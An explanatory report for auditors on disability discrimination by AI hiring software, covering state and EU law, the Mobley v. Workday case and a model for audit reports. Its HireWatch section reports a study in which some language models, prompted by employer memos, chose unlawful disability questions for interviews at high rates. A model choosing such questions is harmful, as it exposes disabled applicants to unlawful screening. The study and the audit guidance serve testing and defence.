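California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing employment discrimination law, which covers physical and mental disability, to software that screens or ranks applicants. Under the regulations, a system that measures reaction time or analyses facial expressions may disadvantage disabled people, and the employer may need to provide an accommodation. The regulations don't require an audit, but if an applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that finds its software scores disabled applicants lower and does nothing about it could therefore have a weaker defence.

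State lawmakers were also considering new testing and transparency duties in July, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers may not use AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, such as disabled people, and they must give notice that they use it. This law doesn't require an audit either.

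From the end of June 2026, Colorado's original AI law would have required employers using high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state has since revised the law, so employers there should rely on the revised text, rather than older summaries, for their duties and the starting date.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, allow for human oversight and meet EU accessibility requirements, which are particularly relevant to timed tests and games. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2,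 2027. Employers should check the amended text for the current date.

A separate EU ban, in effect since February 2, 2025, forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other biometric data, with narrow medical and safety exceptions. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. An auditor who finds such a feature in a European interview system should report it as a legal problem, even if disabled and non-disabled volunteers get the same scores.

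### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on hiring software includes disability claims, but no court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages disabled people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time, once within 55 minutes (Dobson, 2026, *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook*).

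Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, including under the ADA, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. The judge rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact.

A second plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. In March 2026 the judge dismissed her disability claim because it contained "no factual allegations" about how the tools discriminated against people with physical disabilities (HR Dive, 2026). Her amended complaint described proxies such as employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery.

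On June 22, the judge allowed this claim to proceed, along with claims under California law. The ruling was narrow because Workday had argued only that Hughes wasn't permitted to add the proxy theory, and did not challenge whether the theory was sufficient, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

The plaintiffs asked the court in September to let them sue on behalf of large groups of applicants. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications and are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics.

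Workday opposed the request on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- Employers decide whom to reject, and each one chooses whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them.
- The three disputed features came from two different companies and were trained on different data.
- Applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

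The third argument is weaker than it looks because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly describe rejections wherever they applied, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the features changed the rejection rate. Workday's statement about protected characteristics also doesn't answer Hughes, because a model can penalise an employment gap left by cancer treatment without identifying cancer.

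The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete. A rejection after 55 minutes suggests automation, but a simple rule, such as a required licence, could have caused it rather than an AI score. The proxy claim is still an allegation, and nobody has published measurements of how these features score employment gaps.

An auditor with access could add medical leave to a set of applications and run both versions through each feature. If the applications with medical leave scored lower, that would support the proxy theory for that feature. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the employers had the feature switched on and that it affected their decisions. The proposed classes cover six years of applications, and testing today's software can't establish how an earlier version behaved. The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

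### Whether models avoid unlawful questions

A model that conducts or helps prepare interviews could break the ban on disability questions before it scores anyone. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested this by asking 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. Federal law makes 50 of the questions unlawful, including 15 about disability, such as "How many days were you sick last year?" Nine American attorneys checked the bank and agreed with 86.7% of the "unlawful" labels.

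A model choosing at random would pick unlawful questions 25% of the time. When the models received only information about the job, none picked them more than 6.6% of the time. The researchers then added employer memos. One was a company policy that made certain personal areas a mandatory part of the assessment, and another said the firm's insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing conditions.

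These memos had a large effect on some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions when it received only the job duties, but 63.4% of its choices were unlawful under the policy memo, far more than random selection would produce. Among human resources professionals, the unlawful share rose from 1.2% to 11.6%. Under the insurance memo, 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices were unlawful, compared with 0.6% for the newer GPT-5.4.

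Under pressure, the models chose each disability question about three times as often as each question about race or colour. One popular choice, "Do you need reasonable accommodation to perform this job?", can force applicants to reveal a disability before an offer, even though it sounds helpful. An employer can lawfully describe the hiring process and invite applicants to request any accommodation they need for it.

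An instruction naming the relevant laws reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average from 36.9% to 1.2% across the four memos tested. Adding the full legal text made little further difference for most models, which suggests that they had already learned the rules but didn't always apply them.

HireWatch tests which questions a model chooses but doesn't test its decisions about applicants, so a model could do well on it and still reject disabled people. The models also had to pick from a fixed list, which is easier to score than a real conversation. To test a live interview system, an auditor should load the employer's actual policies and prompts, run complete interviews and check every question, including follow-ups about employment gaps.

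### What an audit report should contain

A report should give readers enough detail to repeat the audit and judge how far its results apply. The first part might look like this for an invented audit:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Résumé ranker version 4.2, with the employer's parser, prompt and cutoff of 70, tested October 5–9, 2026 |
| Decision | Shortlisting for accounting jobs |
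| Profiles | 24 profiles written by 11 disabled accountants, whom the auditor paid |
| Expected results | Recorded September 14, before the first run; reviewers disagreed about two |
| Applications | 590 base applications, each with a placebo version and a version for each disability tested by résumé |
| Independence | The employer paid for the audit and could correct facts but not change findings |

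The report should describe the writers' relevant experience without identifying anyone who wants to keep a disability private. It should also include the similarity metric, the wording of the signals (unless the suite must stay secret) and any changes made after testing began.

The results need a separate row for each disability. If b applicants lose a place when the disability signal replaces the placebo, c gain one and there are n pairs, an approximate 95% interval for the net loss is

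(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

| Disability | Pairs | Lost a place | Gained a place | Net loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 590 | 47 | 24 | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Depression | 590 | 30 | 27 | 0.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 |
| Hand tremor (timed test) | 40 | 6 | 2 | 10.0 | −3.5 to 23.5 |
| Epilepsy | 0 | – | – | Not tested | – |

The audit found a penalty for blindness. For depression, it found no clear difference, and a net loss of much more than three points is unlikely. The result for hand tremor is inconclusive because the interval includes both a small gain and a very large loss. Reporting only statistical significance would group hand tremor with depression, although hand tremor urgently needs more testing. The interval for hand tremor is also rough because it is based on only eight changed decisions, so an exact method would be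 better.

The table includes a row for epilepsy so that nobody mistakes a missing test for a pass. The report should likewise list untested combinations, accommodations and parts of the system, and explain why the auditor left them out, for example because the vendor refused access to the parser.

The auditor shouldn't certify that the system "complies with the ADA". The report can state that a test screened out volunteers who used screen readers, and it can say whether the employer supplied evidence that the test is job-related. Whether that evidence is good enough is a legal question. The report should work with a screen reader and include a plain-language summary, since disabled applicants are among the people most likely to need it.

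Each problem needs a remedy, a person responsible and a deadline. For the blindness penalty, the employer might stop using the ranker's score for accounting jobs until the vendor fixes it, then run the same tests and a new hidden set on the repaired version. Many blind applicants won't have mentioned their disability, so the employer should also have people review every application that the faulty version scored just below the cutoff, and not try to guess who was blind.
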